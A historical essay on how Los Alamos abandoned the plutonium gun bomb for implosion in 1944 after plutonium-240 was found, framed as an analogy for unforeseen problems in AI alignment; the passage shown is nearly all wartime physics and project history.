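# The 1944 plutonium implosion crisis in the Manhattan Project and what it suggests about surprises in AI alignment

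## Nuclear fission, plutonium and the wartime bomb programme

In 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to abandon one of its two bomb designs. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had planned a plutonium bomb that would work like a cannon, firing one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring and summer of 1944 its physicists found that plutonium made in nuclear reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun to join the pieces in time. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944 and reorganized around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium inward from all sides. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the episode, implosion "looked like a long shot" that summer. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

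People who think about AI alignment cite this story. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and nobody knows whether it involves hard problems that current plans do not allow for. Los Alamos met a problem of that kind when the project had nearly finished the first of its big plutonium reactors, and solved it before the war ended. How far the comparison holds depends on what the physicists knew beforehand, what they had kept in reserve, and how quickly an experiment could show them that they were wrong.

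### Fission, chain reaction and critical mass

An atom's nucleus consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines which element the atom is and how it behaves chemically. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium has 92 protons. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, with 143.

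In late 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that the products included barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and Frisch named the process fission. Enrico Fermi had already produced fission in Rome in 1934 without recognizing it (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*).

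A single fission releases roughly 200 million electronvolts of energy. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) compares this with the few electronvolts per molecule released by burning paper. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, about 2.5 on average for uranium-235. If each neutron splits another nucleus, one fission leads to two or three more, then about six, then about sixteen, in a chain reaction.

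Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which fission makes new neutrons as fast as the material loses them. A bigger lump has more volume for each unit of surface area, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. In a compressed lump, a neutron passes more nuclei on its way out, so a piece too small to sustain a chain reaction at normal density may sustain one when compressed. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, an article on the lectures that opened the laboratory's work in April 1943, expresses the condition in terms of the core's radius multiplied by its density.

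Reactors and bombs both run on chain reactions, but at very different speeds. The first reactor, which Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, held natural uranium in a lattice of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the chain reaction continues even though uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's official report of 1945, gives two reasons why no bomb can work this way. Slow neutrons take so long to act that the explosion would be feeble, and a reactor is ordinarily far too big to carry. A bomb must run on fast neutrons, which means removing most of the uranium-238 or using plutonium.

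### Why plutonium looked like the easier material

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92 protons and so share the same chemistry, which meant that no chemical process of the time could separate them. Engineers had to rely on the difference in mass, which is only three neutrons in a nucleus of 238 particles. One method sent a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope slightly more. Gosling reports that a single instrument using 1940 equipment would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. The industrial plant was so large that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind its magnets, because copper was scarce.

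Plutonium offered a way round this, and it could be made from uranium-238, the unwanted 99 per cent of natural uranium. When a uranium-238 nucleus in a reactor absorbs a neutron, the product decays into neptunium, element 93, and then into plutonium-239, which has 94 protons. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified the new element in February 1941 and by May had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists could dissolve the irradiated fuel and extract the plutonium with reagents. This was still difficult, because the fuel was dangerously radioactive and a production plant had to scale up Seaborg's laboratory procedure roughly a billion times.

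The chemical methods that separate plutonium from uranium cannot separate one isotope of plutonium from another. Some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, and the amount of plutonium-240 grows the longer the uranium stays in. The two isotopes differ by one neutron, while uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ by three, so separating plutonium isotopes by mass would be harder than separating uranium isotopes.

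### Stray neutrons and predetonation

Every piece of bomb material contains some neutrons before anyone sets off a chain reaction. This is its neutron background, and it has two important sources. (Cosmic rays supply a few neutrons too, but Reed calculates that they are far too rare to matter.)

One source of neutrons is spontaneous fission, in which a heavy nucleus occasionally splits and releases neutrons without being struck by one. Each isotope has a fixed rate of spontaneous fission, which is very low in uranium-235 and plutonium-239 and very high in plutonium-240.

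The other source of neutrons is impurities in the metal. Uranium and plutonium decay by emitting alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. An alpha particle that hits the nucleus of a light element can knock a neutron loose, so traces of light elements in the metal produce neutrons steadily. The problem is much worse in plutonium because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, against 705 million years for uranium-235, so atom for atom it emits alpha particles almost thirty thousand times as often. The remedy is to purify the metal, and the chemists working on plutonium in 1943 knew that they had to meet an extreme standard.

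A few stray neutrons matter because they can start the chain reaction too early. A bomb keeps its material below critical mass until the last moment, then brings it together quickly. As the material comes together, it becomes critical well before it is fully assembled. A neutron that starts the chain reaction between these two points causes predetonation. The core heats, expands and loses density until it is no longer critical, and the reaction stops after splitting very few nuclei. Expansion also stops the reaction in a properly assembled core after only a small fraction of the material has fissioned, but predetonation prevents most of even that fission.

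Stray neutrons appear at random. If an average of *m* neutrons able to start a chain reaction appear during the dangerous interval, the chance that none appears is e^(−*m*). When *m* is 0.1, the bomb escapes predetonation about nine times in ten; when *m* is 3, about once in twenty; when *m* is 7, less than once in a thousand. Since *m* is the rate at which these neutrons appear multiplied by the length of the interval, a designer can reduce it by lowering the rate or shortening the interval. Purification lowers the rate when impurities cause the neutrons, but not when spontaneous fission does. In that case, the practical course is to assemble the core faster.

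### Two ways to assemble a bomb

The gun method assembles a critical mass by firing one piece of material into another along a barrel. Artillery engineers understood guns, and the design was simple enough that the Americans used their uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without first testing one. But a gun can fire a projectile only so fast. That speed is more than enough for uranium-235, which has a low neutron background. It also looked sufficient for plutonium-239, if chemists could make the metal pure enough. Los Alamos called its plutonium gun bomb Thin Man, a name that the Department of Energy traces to President Roosevelt.

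Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a sphere inward, assembling a critical mass much faster than a gun can. The material has less distance to travel, and a stray neutron has far less time to start the chain reaction too early. Compression also reduces the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, because denser material has a smaller critical mass. The difficulty is that the sphere has to shrink evenly from every side. Early experiments at Los Alamos reached only low speeds and did not achieve this.

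### Places and people

The laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa, had the job of designing the bombs. According to *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), a bomb had to be ready for production by the time usable quantities of bomb material arrived. The same history, most of it written in 1946 and 1947, says that many of the problems "could not even be anticipated until the work was well under way". But according to another account of the laboratory, *Los Alamos*, the staff of 1943 already understood the theory of the weapon in outline and foresaw many of the engineering problems in a general way.

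Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had the plants that separated uranium-235. It also had the Clinton reactor, a pilot plant for making plutonium, which supplied Los Alamos with samples from the spring of 1944. Before that, nearly all plutonium had come in microscopic amounts from cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that Ernest Lawrence had developed at Berkeley.

The chemical company DuPont built the full-scale plutonium factory for the Army at Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State. It had three large reactors and chemical plants. Work on the first reactor's water plant began on 27 August 1943, ten weeks before the Clinton reactor first ran. The project thus committed to the factory before anyone had seen plutonium from a reactor of any size.

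Leslie Groves, an Army engineer whose earlier work included building the Pentagon, took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. According to Gosling, he told the reactor designers in Chicago a few weeks later that wrong decisions were better than none, and that they should pursue several designs if no single one stood out, because time was worth more than money. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to direct Los Alamos despite doubts about his left-wing sympathies, administrative inexperience and lack of a Nobel Prize.

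Under Oppenheimer, the naval officer William "Deke" Parsons ran the ordnance work, which covered the guns and, at low priority, implosion. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer carried out the early implosion tests, which received little attention. The mathematician John von Neumann visited late in 1943 and argued that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and less prone to predetonation. The physicist Emilio Segrè led the group that measured spontaneous fission in plutonium. In the summer of 1944, George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert, took over work on the explosive parts of the implosion bomb, and the physicist Robert Bacher became head of a new division that ran implosion experiments and designed the device.

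### Timeline, 1942 to August 1945

The dates follow Gosling's chronology, except that of Segrè's report, which comes from Nagamiya.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 1942 | The Army puts Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction. |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants for uranium-235 and plutonium. |
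| 16 January 1943 | Groves selects Hanford for the plutonium reactors. |
| April 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos. |
| 4 November 1943 | The Clinton reactor starts up at Oak Ridge. |
| Late 1943 | Von Neumann visits Los Alamos to help with implosion. |
| April 1944 | Segrè's group reports plutonium-240 in reactor plutonium. |
| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons Thin Man; Oppenheimer reorganizes the laboratory the same month. |
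| 7 August 1944 | General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, receives a new schedule: implosion bombs perhaps by mid-1945, a uranium gun bomb almost certainly by 1 August 1945. |
| 27 September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor begins operating. |
| 2 February 1945 | The first Hanford plutonium reaches Los Alamos. |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium implosion device in New Mexico. |
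| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima. |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States drops a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki. |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders. |

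## The plan of 1942 and 1943: a plutonium gun, with implosion in reserve

In April 1943, Los Alamos took up a plan for a plutonium gun. Hawkins and colleagues write that the requirements for gun speed and plutonium purity were somewhat beyond the established range, although it seemed that "by rather heroic means they could be met". Oppenheimer had still given the gun priority early that year because the other methods looked worse.

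### Why the gun came first

Guns were a familiar way to get a heavy object moving fast. The new problem was at the far end of the barrel, where the moving piece of plutonium had to meet a second piece and the chain reaction had to start at the right moment. The ordnance staff thought it was difficult but solvable.

Engineers had no comparable experience with implosion. The explosive had to go off over the whole surface of a sphere at the same moment, and nobody knew whether that was possible. The metal inside would pass through conditions that no laboratory had produced. Hawkins and colleagues write that the method seemed "against nature". Physicists also considered a third method, which used the chain reaction itself to help assemble the material, but they calculated that it would need a great deal of material for a weak explosion, and they left it to the theorists.

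The gun method therefore involved the least uncertainty. The plutonium gun received most of the effort because it was harder to build, and the ordnance staff expected to adapt the uranium gun from it without much trouble. They looked for alternatives during the laboratory's first six months, several of which were variations on the gun, such as two or more guns firing at one target. None looked good enough on paper to compete with a single gun.

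According to Hawkins and colleagues, the designers chose the highest speed for Thin Man that seemed practicable, rather than calculating the speed at which predetonation would stop being a danger. They would have liked a much higher one. The existing gun that came closest to it had proved unreliable. The job was easier because the gun had to fire only once. E. L. Rose, a gun expert from an American machine-tool company, showed at the April conferences that a barrel could be far lighter if it didn't need to last. Without that saving, a gun of the required power would have been too big and heavy to put in a bomb. Even with it, Thin Man was so long that the B-29 was the only American aircraft able to carry it, and only if engineers joined the plane's two bomb bays.

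This left very little room to go faster. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the same official history, gives a rule of thumb that the weight of such a gun rises with the square of the speed. If the neutron background had been five times as high as expected, the designers would have needed a gun five times as fast to keep the same odds, and by this rule it would have been twenty-five times as heavy.

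Purity seemed to offer more room for improvement than speed. The laboratory limited most light elements to a few parts per million of the plutonium, a far stricter limit than it set for uranium. The target was hard, but chemists had met hard targets before, and each improvement in purity made the weapon easier to engineer. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, the laboratory at first hardly gave speed and purity equal weight, although a gain in either could make up for a shortfall in the other.

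### The alarm of November 1942

Before Los Alamos existed, the British warned the Americans that impurities might make plutonium impractical for weapons. James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron in 1932, had reached this conclusion. On 14 November 1942 Wallace Akers, the director of the British atomic project, passed it on to James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the American project's senior scientific administrators.

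Conant asked Lawrence, at Berkeley, and Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research in Chicago, about the problem. Both acknowledged that their scientists knew about it, but neither had a ready solution. Conant then told Groves, who set up a committee of Lawrence, Compton, Oppenheimer and Edwin McMillan, a Berkeley physicist who had helped discover neptunium. They concluded that the project could overcome any difficulty by requiring purer plutonium.

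This was a reasonable answer to the question Chadwick had raised. Halving the amount of a light element in the metal roughly halves the neutrons it produces, and there was no obvious point at which this would stop working. But the committee was also forecasting chemistry that nobody could yet practise at any useful scale, because the world's plutonium amounted to a few specks. Two of its four members had just told Conant that they had no ready solution, and they now had only a standard for the chemists to meet.

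The committee's answer did nothing about spontaneous fission, which purification cannot reduce. The physicists knew about this source of neutrons. Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist from Oppenheimer's group, lectured at Los Alamos the following spring. Hawkins and colleagues' summary of his lectures lists cosmic rays, spontaneous fission and impurities as the sources of the neutron background, and treats impurities as the main one. The planners put their effort into the source they thought was largest.

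Whether the committee had ranked the sources correctly depended on how much plutonium-240 the reactors would make along with the plutonium-239. No reactor had run when the committee gave its answer, and the first one, in Chicago, was far too weak to make useful amounts of plutonium. A demand for purity alone gave nobody a reason to measure spontaneous fission, but the committee could have described that risk separately and asked for a measurement as soon as reactor plutonium existed.

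The chemists went on to purify plutonium as well as the committee had said they could. In May 1943 a review committee that Groves had appointed gave Los Alamos responsibility for the final purification and estimated that it would need thirty more chemists and technicians. The laboratory received its first plutonium in October 1943. Until then the chemists practised on uranium and other stand-ins, and drew on experiments that colleagues elsewhere had done with microscopic samples of plutonium. Because dust in the air could contaminate the plutonium, the laboratory put up an air-conditioned building for the work. By August 1944 the chemists were confident of meeting the purity standard in routine production, but the laboratory had given up the plutonium gun in July and no longer needed plutonium that pure.

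### Building before measuring

Groves did not wait for any of this chemistry. On 1 December 1942, seventeen days after Chadwick's doubt reached Conant, he told DuPont to begin design and construction. Gosling notes that this was one day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction. A committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already endorsed moving to the pilot stage. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reports that at the start of January 1943 the Chicago laboratory was well on the way to a process for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel but did not yet have one. Groves selected the Hanford site two weeks later.

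In April 1943 the project had not yet shown that plutonium would release enough neutrons to explode. Physicists had detected fragments from plutonium fission but had not counted the neutrons it released. They expected about as many as uranium-235 releases. A much lower number would have made plutonium far less useful in a bomb, or useless. *Technical Review to August 1944* describes such a result as extremely unlikely but still possible at that time.

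Two further gaps affected uranium as well. Physicists had measured neutrons only from fissions caused by slow neutrons, but a bomb depends on fast ones. They also could not rule out a delay between one fission and the next, and a long enough delay would let the material fly apart before much of it had split.

The first physics experiment that Los Alamos completed, in July 1943, used a barely visible speck of plutonium to show that the metal releases somewhat more neutrons per fission than uranium-235 does. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, the result "justified the decision already taken" to build at Hanford. Hawkins and colleagues write that the experiment was meant to "confirm the wisdom of heavy commitments already made". A second early experiment showed that any delay in releasing neutrons was too short to matter. The laboratory did not check the number of neutrons from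 fast fission until 1944.

The project worked in this seemingly reckless order because its leaders were weighing the harm from delay as well as the harm from a mistake. In the spring of 1943 the laboratory expected to have explosive quantities of uranium-235 or plutonium in about two years, and its leaders believed that each month without a bomb after that would be a month lost to the war. Scientists therefore went to great trouble to get facts early that they could have obtained easily later. For example, metallurgists in Chicago worked out the density of plutonium from a few micrograms. Hawkins and colleagues explain that such facts were valuable because they could influence decisions that nobody could postpone.

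The July measurement of how many neutrons plutonium releases per fission came early enough to influence construction at Hanford. DuPont did not start on the water plant for the first reactor there until late August, so if the result had been disappointing, Groves could still have stopped before most of the work on that reactor. The experiment needed only a speck of plutonium because all plutonium-239 nuclei behave alike, however they were made. But the neutron background depended on how the plutonium had been made, so Los Alamos had to wait for samples from the Clinton reactor to measure it, and by then Hanford was well under way.

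The ordnance work began early for the same reason. Under the original plan, the physicists were to nearly finish their research before large-scale weapons engineering began. Oppenheimer argued against this sequence in a memorandum of March 1943. The review committee, which Lewis also chaired, agreed with him in its report of 10 May and estimated that the new ordnance and engineering work would double the laboratory's staff. Parsons arrived in June to run the ordnance work. The Navy's gun designers started work on the plutonium gun in July, and in September the laboratory began test firing with a converted anti-aircraft gun to learn how different propellants behaved before the real barrels arrived.

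The first two barrels reached Los Alamos on 10 March 1944. Testing went quickly, and by early July the staff had proved the design so thoroughly that they could deform a barrel only by deliberately overloading it. Gosling also counts these tests as a success. The Thin Man gun reached a speed that its designers had doubted they could get reliably, but the neutron background of reactor plutonium, which they had taken as given, ruled it out.

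### Neddermeyer's small group

Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who helped run the government's wartime research, introduced the idea of implosion to the project in 1942. The physicists then planning the bomb gave it little attention because it looked much more complicated than a gun. Tolman himself had done considerable work on gun design by the time Los Alamos opened.

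Neddermeyer came to Los Alamos from the National Bureau of Standards, where he had worked on fuses. At a meeting on ordnance late in April 1943, he presented the first serious theoretical analysis of implosion. He argued that an explosive layer could compress a solid sphere, and that this method would be better than the gun because the material would move faster and over a shorter distance. Hawkins and colleagues write that he was at first "almost alone" in preferring implosion. Oppenheimer put him in charge of a small group to investigate it, as insurance against predetonation in the gun. Kistiakowsky, who later took over the work, said that Neddermeyer deserved full credit for the invention.

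He visited a government explosives laboratory in Bruceton, Pennsylvania, to learn how its staff ran experiments, and had his first implosion test fired there. The result encouraged him. On 4 July 1943 his group fired its first tests at Los Alamos, in a dry gully just south of the laboratory, using explosives packed around hollow steel cylinders. The cylinders came out misshapen.

Implosion stayed in the background that summer in large part because the group could not yet measure fast implosions. It studied each test by recovering the metal and examining its shape, so the explosion had to be weak enough to leave something to examine. People at the laboratory realized that more explosive would drive the metal inward faster and might bring other advantages, but it would also destroy the metal they needed to examine, and instruments that could record the implosion as it happened were not ready.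 The group therefore studied slow implosions, while fast ones, which offered the method's real advantages, remained only an idea.

Parsons kept implosion at low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical. According to the Department of Energy, he and Neddermeyer also did not get along. Their friction is easy to overstate, since in the summer of 1943 nobody had evidence that the gun would fail, and Parsons was short of people for a job that already looked very hard. But it did matter later, because when the laboratory wanted to move faster on implosion, somebody else had to manage the work.

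### What von Neumann changed

When von Neumann came to Los Alamos in the autumn of 1943, he was already an expert on shaped charges, which concentrate the force of an explosion and which armies used to pierce armour. Hawkins and colleagues date the decisive change in implosion's standing to his visit. He first proposed using a shaped charge to bring the plutonium together, and soon accepted that a similar focusing effect would work inside a collapsing sphere, where the metal would speed up as it converged on the centre.

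This made it possible to estimate roughly how fast a large amount of explosive could drive an implosion, and the speed was much higher than a gun's. At that speed the material would come together before a stray neutron was likely to start the chain reaction, even if there were a great many stray neutrons. This led easily to the conclusion that much of the moving metal's energy would go into compressing it when it reached the centre. *Technical Review to August 1944* describes the idea as too far from ordinary experience to grasp quickly, because people think solid metal cannot be squeezed.

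If von Neumann was right, the first bomb could be ready earlier, because it would need less plutonium, and the chemists could relax their standard of purity. Implosion, until then a fallback in case the gun failed, would be the better method even if the gun worked, provided that somebody could make the sphere collapse evenly. He thought that a faster collapse would also be more even.

Much of implosion's appeal in 1943 was that it promised to ease the chemists' work. But a fast implosion leaves little time for any stray neutron to start the chain reaction too early, whether the neutron comes from an impurity or from spontaneous fission. In taking up von Neumann's argument, the laboratory was therefore improving its protection against plutonium-240 before it had found any. The committee of 1942 had answered a doubt about stray neutrons with a remedy for only one source of them. Implosion offered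 broader protection, but it posed an engineering problem that nobody knew how to solve.

### Slow progress after October 1943

The laboratory's Governing Board, made up of Oppenheimer, his division leaders and senior administrative and liaison staff, reviewed implosion on 28 October 1943 and decided to strengthen the work and push it forward. *Technical Review to August 1944* puts implosion level with the gun in priority by the end of 1943, but describes its real priority as rising only slowly, as the laboratory added people and organized them better. The ordnance staff had built their workshops, proving ground and engineering schedule around the gun, and could not redirect them quickly.

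The plant for casting explosives is an example of how practice lagged behind decisions. Implosion experiments needed large charges of uniform quality, and the laboratory's small casting room could not make enough of them. Work on a new plant began that winter. The laboratory scheduled it to be in full operation by April 1944, but it did not run steadily on a reasonable scale until August. Hawkins and colleagues describe it as one of the laboratory's hardest undertakings to administer. Men with experience of casting explosives were nearly impossible to find, so the Army supplied almost the whole staff. A few of these soldiers had worked in a relevant industry and more had some scientific training, usually in chemistry, but the rest were relatively unskilled.

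The management also took months to settle. Kistiakowsky began advising on explosives in the autumn of 1943 and joined the staff in February 1944 as Parsons's deputy for implosion. McMillan, who had sat on the purity committee of 1942, became the deputy for the gun. Their posts were equal in rank, but the gun programme was running smoothly at a constant level, while the implosion programme was growing quickly and had serious technical and organizational problems. In April Kistiakowsky took full charge of the implosion programme's administration, and in June he replaced Neddermeyer as head of the implosion group. Neddermeyer stayed on as an adviser and was reportedly bitter about being replaced.

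The engineers complained instead that they could not find out what they were supposed to build. They had expected experiments to clarify the details of an implosion bomb, but each set of results added new possibilities and parts, and the specifications became less definite. The head of the engineering group resigned in April 1944, pointing out that the design now needed coordination well above the level of a single group. The gun's designers did not have this problem, because they had known roughly what the gun would look like from the beginning.

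### Implosion in April 1944

By the spring of 1944, the theorists and experimenters, who had started from opposite ends of the implosion problem, were further apart than either group had expected. The theorists first tried an approximate method by hand but could not interpret the results. They then set up the equations on IBM punched-card machines, which the laboratory had recently acquired to calculate critical masses for awkward shapes. The machines suited the work well, but the theorists were assuming that the explosion would reach the sphere as a single smooth wave from every side at once.

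Nobody could produce such a wave. The experimenters could only set off the explosive at separate points, and the wave from each point spread outward and ran into its neighbours. They had hoped the difference would not matter much if they spaced the points evenly.

Over the winter the experimenters learned to photograph a collapsing cylinder from the inside by the light of another explosion, and to take very short X-ray exposures of small spheres. By February they had growing evidence that waves were interfering with one another and that the separate points were not going off at the same time. They did not yet think of these as basic defects that they had no technique to correct.

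The first successful flash photographs of imploding cylinders showed serious asymmetries, worse than the recovered metal had suggested, with jets of material shooting ahead of the main mass towards the centre. The recovered pieces had also shown signs of uneven collapse, but the cause of the unevenness had been hard to determine. People at the laboratory offered several explanations for the photographs, including that the jets were optical illusions. This was conceivable because the method was only a few months old and nobody had photographed the inside of an implosion before. If the jets were real, however, an implosion with the techniques then available would not squeeze the sphere evenly, and the benefits that von Neumann had described depended on an even squeeze.

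The implosions the group measured were also considerably slower than the theory predicted, and the measured speeds stayed low as the instruments improved during the spring and summer. By then the laboratory had greatly expanded its facilities for implosion, and had learned from them mainly how large the remaining difficulties were.

It nevertheless began in March 1944 to prepare for a test with real plutonium. The staff considered sites in New Mexico and several other western states, as well as islands off California and Texas. They also worked on ways to recover the plutonium if the device failed to explode, since the metal was too scarce to lose. They considered setting off the test inside a huge pile of sand, but until August they spent most of their effort on the test designing a steel vessel strong enough to contain the blast of the ordinary explosives.

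## How plutonium-240 was found, 1943 to July 1944

The committee that dealt with the British alarm of 1942 asked the chemists for purer plutonium. Meanwhile, in 1942 and 1943, a small group at Berkeley counted spontaneous fissions in uranium and plutonium. Purification cannot reduce the neutrons from these fissions. Emilio Segrè led the group, which included his graduate students and two chemists. He had worked with Fermi in Rome and had left Italy because of the Fascist government's anti-Semitic laws.

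Fermi had suggested that spontaneous fission might happen, and the Berkeley chemist Willard Libby looked for it without success in 1939. The Soviet physicists Flerov and Petrzhak found it in natural uranium in 1940. It mattered to the bomb designers because it put a lower limit on the neutron background. Once impurities supplied fewer neutrons than spontaneous fission did, purifying the metal further would barely reduce that background.

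### Counting a very rare event

Segrè's group spread plutonium in a thin film on a platinum disc and put the disc in a gas-filled chamber with a voltage across it. When a nucleus splits, its fragments tear electrons off the gas atoms. The electrons drift to a metal plate and produce an electrical pulse. An amplifier enlarges the pulse so that a counter can register it, and each pulse of the right size indicates one fission.

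The Berkeley physicists made the plutonium by firing deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at uranium-238 in a cyclotron built for medical work. By 24 June 1943 the group had found that it underwent at most five spontaneous fissions per kilogram per second. That rate was acceptable for the gun, according to *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission*, an article for the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary.

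Nobody had even a gram of plutonium, so the group's early work at Los Alamos used samples of about 20 micrograms. At the highest rate the Berkeley result allowed, a sample of that size would produce about one fission every four months. In the same four months it would emit some 400 billion alpha particles.

The alpha particles interfered with counting fissions. Segrè (1950), in *Spontaneous Fission*, part of a report he had written at Los Alamos in 1945, explains that a fission pulse is ten to twenty times as large as the pulse from one alpha particle, so a counter can ignore alpha particles that arrive singly. But when enough arrive almost together, their pulses add up and the counter registers a fission that never happened. This would occur more often with more plutonium in the chamber, so the group could not make up for the rarity of fission simply by using bigger samples.

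*Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium*, a later Los Alamos report, describes how the group dealt with this problem. They built faster amplifiers, which were less likely to add one pulse to the next. Otto Frisch suggested covering the sample with a metal plate full of small holes, which stopped most of the alpha particles that left at a shallow angle. These particles travel a long way through the gas and make large pulses. The group expected about one false count a century from 600 micrograms of plutonium with the plate, and about one a year from 20 micrograms without it.

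They also tested the equipment with polonium, another element that emits alpha particles, using enough to match the alpha activity of their strongest plutonium sample. They ran the counters for weeks and recorded nothing, which was good evidence that the pulses from plutonium were real fissions.

### Light bulbs and cosmic rays

Other false signals came from outside the chamber. At Berkeley the detectors registered more counts by day than by night, and the group suspected the cellos played in the next room. The cause was the electric lights, which knocked electrons loose inside the apparatus. When the group left a flashlight on at night, the difference disappeared.

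Segrè and his students moved to Los Alamos in June 1943. Radiation at the laboratory's main site would have hidden the few fissions they were looking for, so they set up their instruments in an old log cabin in Pajarito Canyon, 14 miles away, and drove there every day.

The cabin was still exposed to cosmic rays, which produce neutrons in the atmosphere. These neutrons are too few to matter in a bomb, but a single fission caused by one could spoil days of counting. In December 1943 the group noticed that its figures for uranium-238 roughly matched Berkeley's, but its figure for uranium-235 was considerably higher. Most cosmic-ray neutrons are too slow to split uranium-238 but can split uranium-235. Cosmic rays are stronger at Los Alamos, which is more than 2,000 metres above sea level, so the extra fissions were probably not spontaneous.

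The group checked this by surrounding the chambers with material that absorbs slow neutrons. Segrè reports that a cadmium shield cut the fission rate in uranium-235 to about a fourteenth. A screen of boron and paraffin also reduced the count in plutonium. This was good news for both gun designs, because neutrons from cosmic rays had caused much of the apparent spontaneous fission.

By the winter of 1943 to 1944, the evidence on plutonium was reassuring, and it was correct for the samples tested. *Technical Review to August 1944* reports that as the measurements became more reliable, they showed that spontaneous fission in plutonium was slow enough that the neutrons it produced would not be a serious problem. But every sample had come from a cyclotron, and the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor.

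### A mistaken report from Paris

The official history presents the discovery of plutonium-240 as perhaps the best illustration of how research and development were connected at Los Alamos. Two of the steps that led to it came from work on other questions, and one of those steps began with a mistake.

In June 1943 scientists at Los Alamos heard that Frédéric Joliot, a French physicist in occupied Paris, had detected neutrons coming from polonium. He did not think that alpha particles striking light impurities had produced them. If he was right, a material might give off neutrons simply because it gave off alpha particles. Plutonium, which also gives off alpha particles, would then have a neutron background that chemical purification could not remove. The polonium the designers planned to use to start the chain reaction might also be unusable.

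Most people at Los Alamos did not believe the report, because they knew how hard it was to purify polonium and assumed that Joliot's sample was impure. But the Governing Board recorded the report in its minutes and decided to investigate every question connected with spontaneous neutron emission. The laboratory began developing very sensitive neutron counters. It also obtained two grams of radium to produce radon, the easiest alpha emitter to purify, and found no spontaneous neutrons from the radon.

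So the effect did not exist, at least at a detectable level. The scare was still useful, because the board agreed to give Segrè whatever he needed for his work in the canyon. It is unclear whether he would have had the same support without Joliot. Spontaneous fission in plutonium was reason enough to continue, but in the summer of 1943 Segrè's results gave no cause for alarm.

### What resonances in uranium-235 implied

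The other line of research was on a bomb made of uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. Hydrogen slows neutrons, which would ordinarily make the explosion weak. The bomb could work only if slower neutrons split uranium-235 so much more readily that this made up for their slowness. Physicists therefore measured how readily uranium-235 splits at a range of low neutron energies.

Their measurements weakened the case for the hydride bomb. They also revealed resonances, narrow bands of energy in which fission becomes much more likely. In quantum theory, a sharply defined energy goes with a long lifetime, so a nucleus that absorbs a neutron at a sharp resonance may last a comparatively long time before it breaks up. In that time it may emit its extra energy as a gamma ray and keep the neutron without splitting, a process called radiative capture.

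Segrè's group had independent evidence for the same thing. Some of its measurements of neutron absorption were consistently too high, a discrepancy that would vanish if uranium-235 captured a substantial share of the neutrons it absorbed without splitting. Experiments that began early in 1944 confirmed this. For every 100 slow neutrons that split a uranium-235 nucleus, about 16 were captured.

Plutonium-239 becomes plutonium-240 when it captures a neutron, so physicists expected reactor plutonium to contain plutonium-240 before anyone had detected it. In the early summer of 1944, the laboratory's cyclotron group found that plutonium-239 undergoes about 50 captures for every 100 fissions. At that rate, about a third of the slow neutrons that plutonium-239 absorbs in a reactor turn it into plutonium-240.

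Capture, in which a nucleus absorbs a neutron without fissioning, was at first welcome news. Physicists had calculated the number of neutrons released per fission from experiments that measured the number released per neutron absorbed. If some absorbed neutrons caused no fission, each fission had to release more neutrons than they had thought. They expected capture to be rarer at the high neutron energies inside a bomb, so the bomb material looked better than before. But capture in reactors was also producing plutonium-240, the isotope that would make the plutonium gun unworkable.

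### The first plutonium from a reactor

Clinton plutonium differed from cyclotron plutonium because it had spent far longer in a dense stream of neutrons. Plutonium-240 forms when uranium-238 captures a neutron and the resulting plutonium-239 captures another. In lightly irradiated fuel, the amount of plutonium-239 grows in proportion to the irradiation and the amount of plutonium-240 grows with the square of the irradiation, so plutonium-240's share of the plutonium roughly doubles when the irradiation doubles. In cyclotron samples, that share was too small to notice.

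In the spring of 1944 the group built equipment that could measure five milligrams of plutonium at once, about 250 times as much as the early samples. At the highest fission rate that the 1943 result allowed, five milligrams would produce about two fissions a day, enough to measure the rate within weeks.

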